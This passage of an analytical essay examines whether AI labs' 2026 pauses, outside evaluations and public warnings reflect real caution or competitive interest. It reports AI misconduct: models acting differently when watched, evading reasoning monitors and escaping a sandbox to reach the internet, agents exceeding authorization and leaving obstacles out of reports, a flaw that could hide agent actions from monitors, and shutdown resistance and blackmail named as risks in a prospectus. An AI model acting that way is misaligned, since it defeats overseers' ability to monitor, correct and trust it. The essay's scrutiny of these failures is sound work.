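The release of GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Astra often recognised when it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

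The testers had found that their methods could no longer clearly show whether Astra was dangerous, and another month of the same tests might not have helped. OpenAI also included sections on the outside alignment tests, by AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research, in the system card. But a company that required evidence of safety before a release would have held Astra back. OpenAI was evidently prepared to rely on its safeguards without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

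80,000 Hours connects this decision with competition. That is a plausible inference from OpenAI's incentives, but it isn't direct evidence of the company's reasons.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI also made some expensive decisions that slowed its research. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and delayed its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models covered.

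OpenAI also changed what happens after an alarm. In June, on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop a suspicious test. Now, if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The break-in and one of OpenAI's own rules seem to have caused the August pause. The rule requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and by 7 August the company thought Astra might be Critical. In this case the rule appears to have delayed OpenAI, though critics can fairly complain that the company wrote it and judges its own compliance.

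The new defences soon failed. In September a research model in a supposedly sealed training environment used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own systems. A few services still had some connection to the outside world, for purposes such as logging, and the agents found flaws in almost all of them that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

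Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had repaired the flaws and cut off live internet access. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

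OpenAI resumed training about three weeks before it announced the restart on 23 October. A rival waiting for OpenAI to restart would have been misled during that time. The delay matters little if each company pauses for its own reasons, but Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that companies that want to slow down together would need to know about a restart much sooner.

### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

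In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Those are safety faults, but they also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its authority and then describes its work badly.

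GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, did not clearly correct the second fault. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to system card passages quoted by thezvi. OpenAI's published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model could still be an improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra.

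Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing fits a commercial motive but is weak evidence of one, since a company that had repaired its model would also want to release it. OpenAI was not rushing everything, as it had postponed its own share sale until the next year.

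Heavy spending creates pressure to release models. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Frontier laboratories will have to earn a profit on that spending, partly by keeping customers from switching to cheaper models. They can accept a delay of a few weeks more easily than a permanent loss of customers.

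The day after the November release, OpenAI described its approach as pacing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI has also begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

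They have not made OpenAI slow. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, another model with a Critical rating, though only to vetted customers. Its researchers had used the model to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. So OpenAI's pauses had ended by November, but many of the safeguards it added during them remained.

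Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November too. At the end of that month, Amodei announced the six-week delay to pre-training and the halt to general releases of new frontier models. Fable 5.2 was then roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put Fable ahead at its most expensive setting and tied with its rivals at a more reasonable one, while the research group Epoch AI rated the two models equal. A company with a new, competitive model on sale loses less by waiting than one that has fallen behind, so Anthropic chose to stop when it had fairly little to lose.

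The delay is still a sacrifice that no law required, and it goes beyond what Anthropic committed to in its weakened policy. Amodei wants to show that a company can slow down and then persuade others to follow, so competition may have encouraged this pause rather than discouraged it. But by then OpenAI had been training again for two months, and neither company had made its restraint depend on the other's.

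### What outside evaluators can see

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about outside evaluators within a day, which makes the two promises a more direct test of Amodei's "race to the top."

Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they may publish their findings without approval, and Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly what kinds of information Anthropic has removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

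UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those at the bottom, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish them, so the company can suppress some outside evaluations.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report, even though the redactions its new terms permit sound narrow. METR had begun that work before Anthropic announced the terms, so different rules may have applied. If the new terms did apply, they permit more redaction than their wording suggests.

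In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. He would still rather have six evaluators than none. Evaluators who see internal records can at least find problems that nobody outside would think to test for.

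OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, considers them good choices but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention that pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this is a first phase, with more access to follow. He was more encouraged when OpenAI later published data on how its base models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed over time. OpenAI suggested that such data could help people pace frontier AI development.

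Anthropic's example therefore had some effect on OpenAI, though more on what it promised than on what it did. Government pressure has probably helped too. Anthropic itself cites the accord, and the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

More access will not settle every doubt about evaluators' independence. Mills reports that evaluators and laboratories often share investors and funders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. This rule would remove the most obvious conflict of interest but not social and professional ties.

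### How other developers compare

The best-known comparison of companies is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, using public information and what the companies told them. The grades covered six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

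NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes a report that graded AI companies on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company earned an A in any area. Meta rose two places to fourth, and xAI fell three to seventh. France's Mistral was last. The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, were all in the bottom half, though the article gives two different places for DeepSeek. That leaves second and third place for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

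The grades partly measure willingness to answer questions. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to the institute's survey, and all four were among the bottom five. A company could score badly despite taking good precautions in private, or score well because it has excellent documents and then lose track of its agents. The index came out days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so its grades don't reflect the incidents or the pauses that followed.

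Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a tracker published in December found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once people have copies, the developer can't withdraw them or monitor their use, so a pause like OpenAI's wouldn't affect models already in circulation.

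Competition is only one possible reason for the low grades. Several of the low-ranked companies compete by giving models away, but Mistral says the index doesn't suit its approach to developing AI. A smaller company may also have less money to spend on safety. Even the richest companies did badly on existential safety, where the reviewers called efforts across the industry "entirely inadequate". The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its index is understandably demanding in this area, but Hubinger also has doubts about Anthropic's own plans.

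The index also criticises companies for reversing their bans on military use. Krishan (2026) notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but that the reviewers also singled it out for "questionable military engagements". Commercial rivalry could explain why companies want government contracts, but not everything, because the Pentagon has banned Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety.

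There is less evidence about what other developers did in the autumn. Google released frontier models rapidly between mid-October and mid-November, while OpenAI was talking about pacing. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House Accord, so the auditors' first reports may allow a fairer comparison.

### Rules the companies did not write

A few outside rules already bind the laboratories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, including the code of practice for general-purpose models. It says that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

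The law has affected how OpenAI handles at least one kind of risk. In 2025 the company moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, choosing instead to handle it through its rules on model behaviour and limits on political campaigning. But the framework it wrote for regulators covers harmful manipulation, which it can't remove from a regulator's list of risks as easily as from its own.

No federal statute sets safety standards for frontier models, and the accord is voluntary, but the US government has considerable power in practice. In June it blocked Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners for more than two weeks, citing national security. Three bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, are before Congress or in draft and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's requirement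 for approval before every release would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

### Is it recklessness?

The Model Penal Code defines recklessness as conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under that definition, the answer for the risk of agents breaking into other people's systems, as some already have, differs from the answer for the risk of a catastrophe, which has not happened.

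Awareness of the risk is the element with the strongest evidence for both. OpenAI wrote in August that its ability to understand, align and secure its models must stay ahead of their rapidly accelerating capabilities, so it knew what could go wrong if that ability fell behind. Insiders at several companies have estimated the odds of extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told Mills that people at the companies continually discuss whether they should stop.

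A company can be aware of a risk without disregarding it, though, and one that pauses and pays for more monitoring is giving the risk some attention. When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests in July, its leaders could say they had not understood the warnings. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it could hardly make the same excuse for another break-in.

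That number also shows that the risk of break-ins is substantial, even though the known harm has been modest. Whether the risk of catastrophe is substantial depends on the disputed questions of timing and control. Hubinger would have no doubt that it is, while Huang would see no risk to disregard.

The Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. Comparing the companies with one another is a poor way to judge that, because if they all took the same unreasonable risk, none would stand out.

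The main dispute is over whether competition justifies what the laboratories did. OpenAI's own pauses undermine the excuse that competition left no room for precautions against break-ins. The company stopped important training for two weeks and then for 11 days, cut training off from the internet and accepted the extra cost of monitoring, yet in November it still had a model about level with Anthropic's best. The right precautions look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time, but OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the internet as early as May. It could apparently have taken many of these precautions before July without falling behind.

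Being able to spare a few weeks proves much less when the risk is a catastrophe. Kokotajlo doesn't believe that AI can be scaled safely, and wants the leading companies to stop using their enormous computing power to improve their models. Better monitoring can't justify continuing to scale if he is right. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to scale the models safely. If so, the benefits of AI could justify a good deal of remaining risk.

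The laboratories' remaining defence is that rivals would build the same systems anyway. This defence works only if no safer course is open, so a company that relies on it should be trying to make a joint slowdown possible. Amodei has asked for a binding law and has begun to slow down before getting one, which supports his case. Anthropic's policy change in February weakens it, because the company gave up a promise to stop, which its rivals could have been pressed to match.

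## How rivalry shapes what each side says

Amodei's request for a binding law is harder to take at face value because the law could also help Anthropic. Nearly everyone prominent in this dispute benefits from being believed, including those who call AI harmless and those who say it has reached human level.

### What "AGI" was worth to OpenAI

A company that says it has built AGI may hope to convince customers that its models are the best available and investors that it is worth more. For years the term also had legal consequences for OpenAI. Microsoft, which first invested in the company in 2019, held rights to OpenAI's technology and sold its models through the Azure cloud service. Under a provision known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose access if OpenAI created a system that met the Charter's definition of AGI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised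 AI deal* (2026). This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains that the companies weakened the AGI clause before they dropped it. In October 2025, during OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business, Microsoft secured important rights until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, and an independent panel was to rule on any announcement of AGI. In April 2026 the companies abolished both the clause and the panel. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 however far the technology advances, and that OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue until 2030. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," said a person familiar with Microsoft's position. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive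 Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports a further revision in July, but this may not have been a new change, because the April deal had already ended Microsoft's exclusive rights.

So when Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September, he could not have been trying to free OpenAI from Microsoft. He still had a commercial motive, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days earlier, according to Hindustan Times, which would be an odd thing to say if OpenAI planned to use AGI as a selling point. Now that the panel is gone, nobody is responsible for deciding whether Brockman is right.

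### Who profits from alarm and who from calm

If a company warns that its model can break into well-defended networks, customers may reasonably conclude that the model can also handle their programming. Anthropic has a further reason to talk about danger, because it courts business customers by stressing how careful it is, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *The State of AI* argues that for five years existential risk was "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because doing so set the company apart from competitors.

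Calling for a slowdown has become more expensive. AI stocks fell after the September calls, and Anthropic now has its own share price. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November. Amodei's 1.3 per cent of the company was then worth almost $20 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). A speech that lowered the share price by a tenth would therefore cost him nearly $2 billion on paper.

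Reassuring the public can be just as profitable. Huang put the chance of doom at zero while running Nvidia, and a slowdown in training would reduce demand for its chips. Amodei also wants to restrict chip sales to China, which gives Nvidia another reason to dislike his warnings. Developers of open-weight models would suffer from any rule that treated publishing a model as dangerous. Mills notes that these models can be cheaper to run, so they threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales. She also reports that some people consider them safer, and that Krishnaswamy of Palantir recommended them as one way to scale AI safely.

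LeCun's company, AMI Labs, will look like a better investment if people come to believe that language models are a dead end. That can't explain all his views, since he and Zador argued in 2019, long before AMI Labs existed, that machines would not become ambitious. But he worked for Facebook at the time, so he wasn't a disinterested observer then either.

Many of these companies also have a stake in their rivals. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Google and Amazon each own about a tenth of Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it. Musk's SpaceX owns xAI, and Anthropic has committed to pay a SpaceX subsidiary $120.5 billion for computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). When Musk wrote "Dario is right", he was agreeing with both a competitor and an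 important customer. His interests are mixed, because xAI might win users if Anthropic slowed down, but Anthropic could not pay its bills if it failed.

People who leave a laboratory to criticise it can gain an audience, as Coxon did. Kokotajlo now runs a forecasting group that would lose standing if AI progress stalled. But leaving can also be expensive, and Coxon forfeited shares by doing so.

### How much to discount an interested speaker

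A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to trust their word less, but it doesn't change the evidence about the claim itself. House fires are a real danger, for example, even though people who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of them.

How much to discount a claim depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous. A disinterested tester would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, so the tester's warning raises the chance to 90 per cent. A company that profits from alarm might also warn about 90 per cent of dangerous models, but about 60 per cent of safe ones too, so its warning raises the chance only to 60 per cent. If the company would warn equally often either way, its warning leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

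Now suppose warnings hurt the company's sales, so it warns about only 30 per cent of dangerous models and 1 per cent of safe ones. A warning from this company raises the chance that the model is dangerous to about 97 per cent. The company stays silent about most dangerous models, but people should take its warnings very seriously because it so rarely warns about safe ones. For the same reason, an admission against interest is usually better evidence than a boast.

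Listeners can check some arguments for themselves, whatever the speaker's interests, such as LeCun's reasoning about prediction or the arithmetic about a robot and its off switch. They need to trust speakers who report things that only those speakers can see, such as OpenAI's account of what its leaders understood in early July, or Anthropic's assurance that the evidence it removed from METR's report was commercially sensitive. A speaker's interest should lower confidence most in statements of this second kind, particularly if the speaker loses nothing by being wrong.

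### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun says the large AI companies are exaggerating danger to try to achieve regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to serve their own interests. In October 2025, Sacks, then the government's AI czar, accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering".

They are right that regulation can favor large developers. Suppose a law required an audit that cost every developer $5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, so it would take in that much in less than an hour. A start-up with annual revenue of $10 million would have to spend half of it on the audit. Anthropic could dislike the audit and still benefit, because the law would keep new competitors away.

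Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, covers only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its fuller duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law doesn't affect a start-up that adapts somebody else's model for dentists. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted, is more likely to reach a smaller developer, because its strictest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and don't depend on revenue. A rule that required government approval before every release would be worse for small companies, unless it exempted them, because they have fewer lawyers and less money to get through a delay.

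Size thresholds don't fully answer LeCun, because many small companies build on open-weight models trained by larger companies. If the law makes a larger company responsible for whatever other people do with its models, it may stop publishing them. The small companies would then be exempt from the law but left without those models to build on.

Good evidence of regulatory capture would include lobbying by Anthropic for thresholds low enough to cover start-ups, or for exemptions that fit its own practices. Internal documents that discussed a safety rule mainly as a way to hurt competitors would be stronger evidence. Anthropic merely benefiting from a rule would be weak evidence, since a good rule can also help the company's business.

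The record so far counts against the simplest version of the charge. Anthropic backed a law with a generous exemption for small firms, and Amodei's November plan is aimed at frontier companies, including his own. The plan would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. That would interfere with Anthropic's core plan, which, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is to have its models build their successors. Thezvi also writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

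The charge is stronger when it concerns foreign competitors. Restrictions on chip exports and on distillation would burden Chinese developers and do Anthropic little harm. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone could also help whoever was ahead when it began, by making it harder for others to catch up. Amodei has a security argument for each of these measures. Their usefulness to Anthropic doesn't refute those arguments, but it is a good reason for someone else to draft the details.

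### Warnings in a share prospectus

On 26 October Anthropic published its preliminary prospectus, the document that tells investors what they would be buying. American law makes a company, and the officers and directors who sign such a document, liable for seriously misleading statements and omissions, but executives can be vaguer in essays and interviews.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to keep running. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company may be unable to insure itself adequately, because the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident. Models that help build their successors could also pass on flaws that are hard to detect.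 Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that, in a draft reviewed by Reuters, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

The length of the list proves little. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose many risks. They have good reason to, since investors can sue a company over a danger it omits but will rarely sue over a listed one that never materialises. A prospectus is therefore more useful for checking reassuring statements than alarming ones.

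The filing's wording is more revealing. thezvi, who read it closely, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical matter, and plays down both the danger and what it would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic writes that AI "could" pose such risks, a statement that Hubinger and someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could equally accept. The company says safety work is expensive, but the draft gave no figure for its spending. In October, Anthropic had said that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing in a sample week in July.

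Anthropic repeated its warning in a filing for which it is legally liable, though in milder terms than its own alignment chief uses. Lawyers' caution could explain the milder wording, as could a wish not to frighten investors. Either way, the filing is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic will exaggerate danger whenever there is money to raise.

### Four tests of sincerity

An essay or an interview shows little about whether the speaker believes a claim. Better signs are whether the speaker loses something by making it, repeats it under legal liability, supports rules that would bind the speaker too, and lets outsiders check it.

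| Speaker and claim | Pays a price? | Repeats it under liability? | Backs rules that bind the speaker? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: AGI is here | No obvious one | Not so far, and OpenAI made no formal claim at launch | The claim implies no particular rule | Yes, by testing the model, though definitions differ |
| Amodei: AI is advancing too fast to be safe | Yes, a six-week delay | Yes, in milder words | Yes, though they might also protect a lead | Partly, since METR has access but can't publish everything |
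| LeCun: language models are a dead end | Little | He has had no occasion to | He wants safety standards but distrusts regulation | Yes, his argument and predictions are public |
| Coxon: the laboratories are gambling with lives | Yes, unvested shares | He has had no occasion to | He no longer runs or works for a laboratory | Partly, since colleagues support him but the records are private |

Passing these tests shows that people believe what they say, but not that they are right, so LeCun's weak results on price and liability don't count against his argument. Anyone can check it by watching whether robots controlled by language models keep improving.

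The test of cost is harder to apply to Amodei than the table suggests. thezvi took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. On 19 November, the day trading began, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Eleven days later Anthropic announced the delay on its own. This went further than the prospectus had led investors to expect, but Anthropic announced it only after they had bought their shares.

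Anthropic's new shareholders can't order it to speed up again. The founders jointly control a single share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, so any decision to race would be theirs. Suppliers constrain the founders more than shareholders do. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that the company has committed about $900 billion to chips, data centres and other computing over the coming decades. Anthropic must pay for much of this whether it uses it or not, while its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its finances and make a default more likely.

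Sharma (2026) therefore proposes a harder test in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*: whether the power to stop a release survives a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not faced that test yet. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $79 billion in November, so it could easily afford a six-week delay.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let in outside evaluators. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they also reached the contract stage of a deal to examine each other's models, but abandoned it. In November Altman questioned whether either company fully understood the other's safety practices, and warned that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking. Mutual testing would have given them some of that understanding, although each would also have had a commercial interest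 in finding faults in the other's models.

OpenAI has filed to go public, so it may soon face the liability test too. It will have to describe its products in a prospectus to investors who can sue. If OpenAI claims in the prospectus that it has built AGI, it will need to say which definition it is using.
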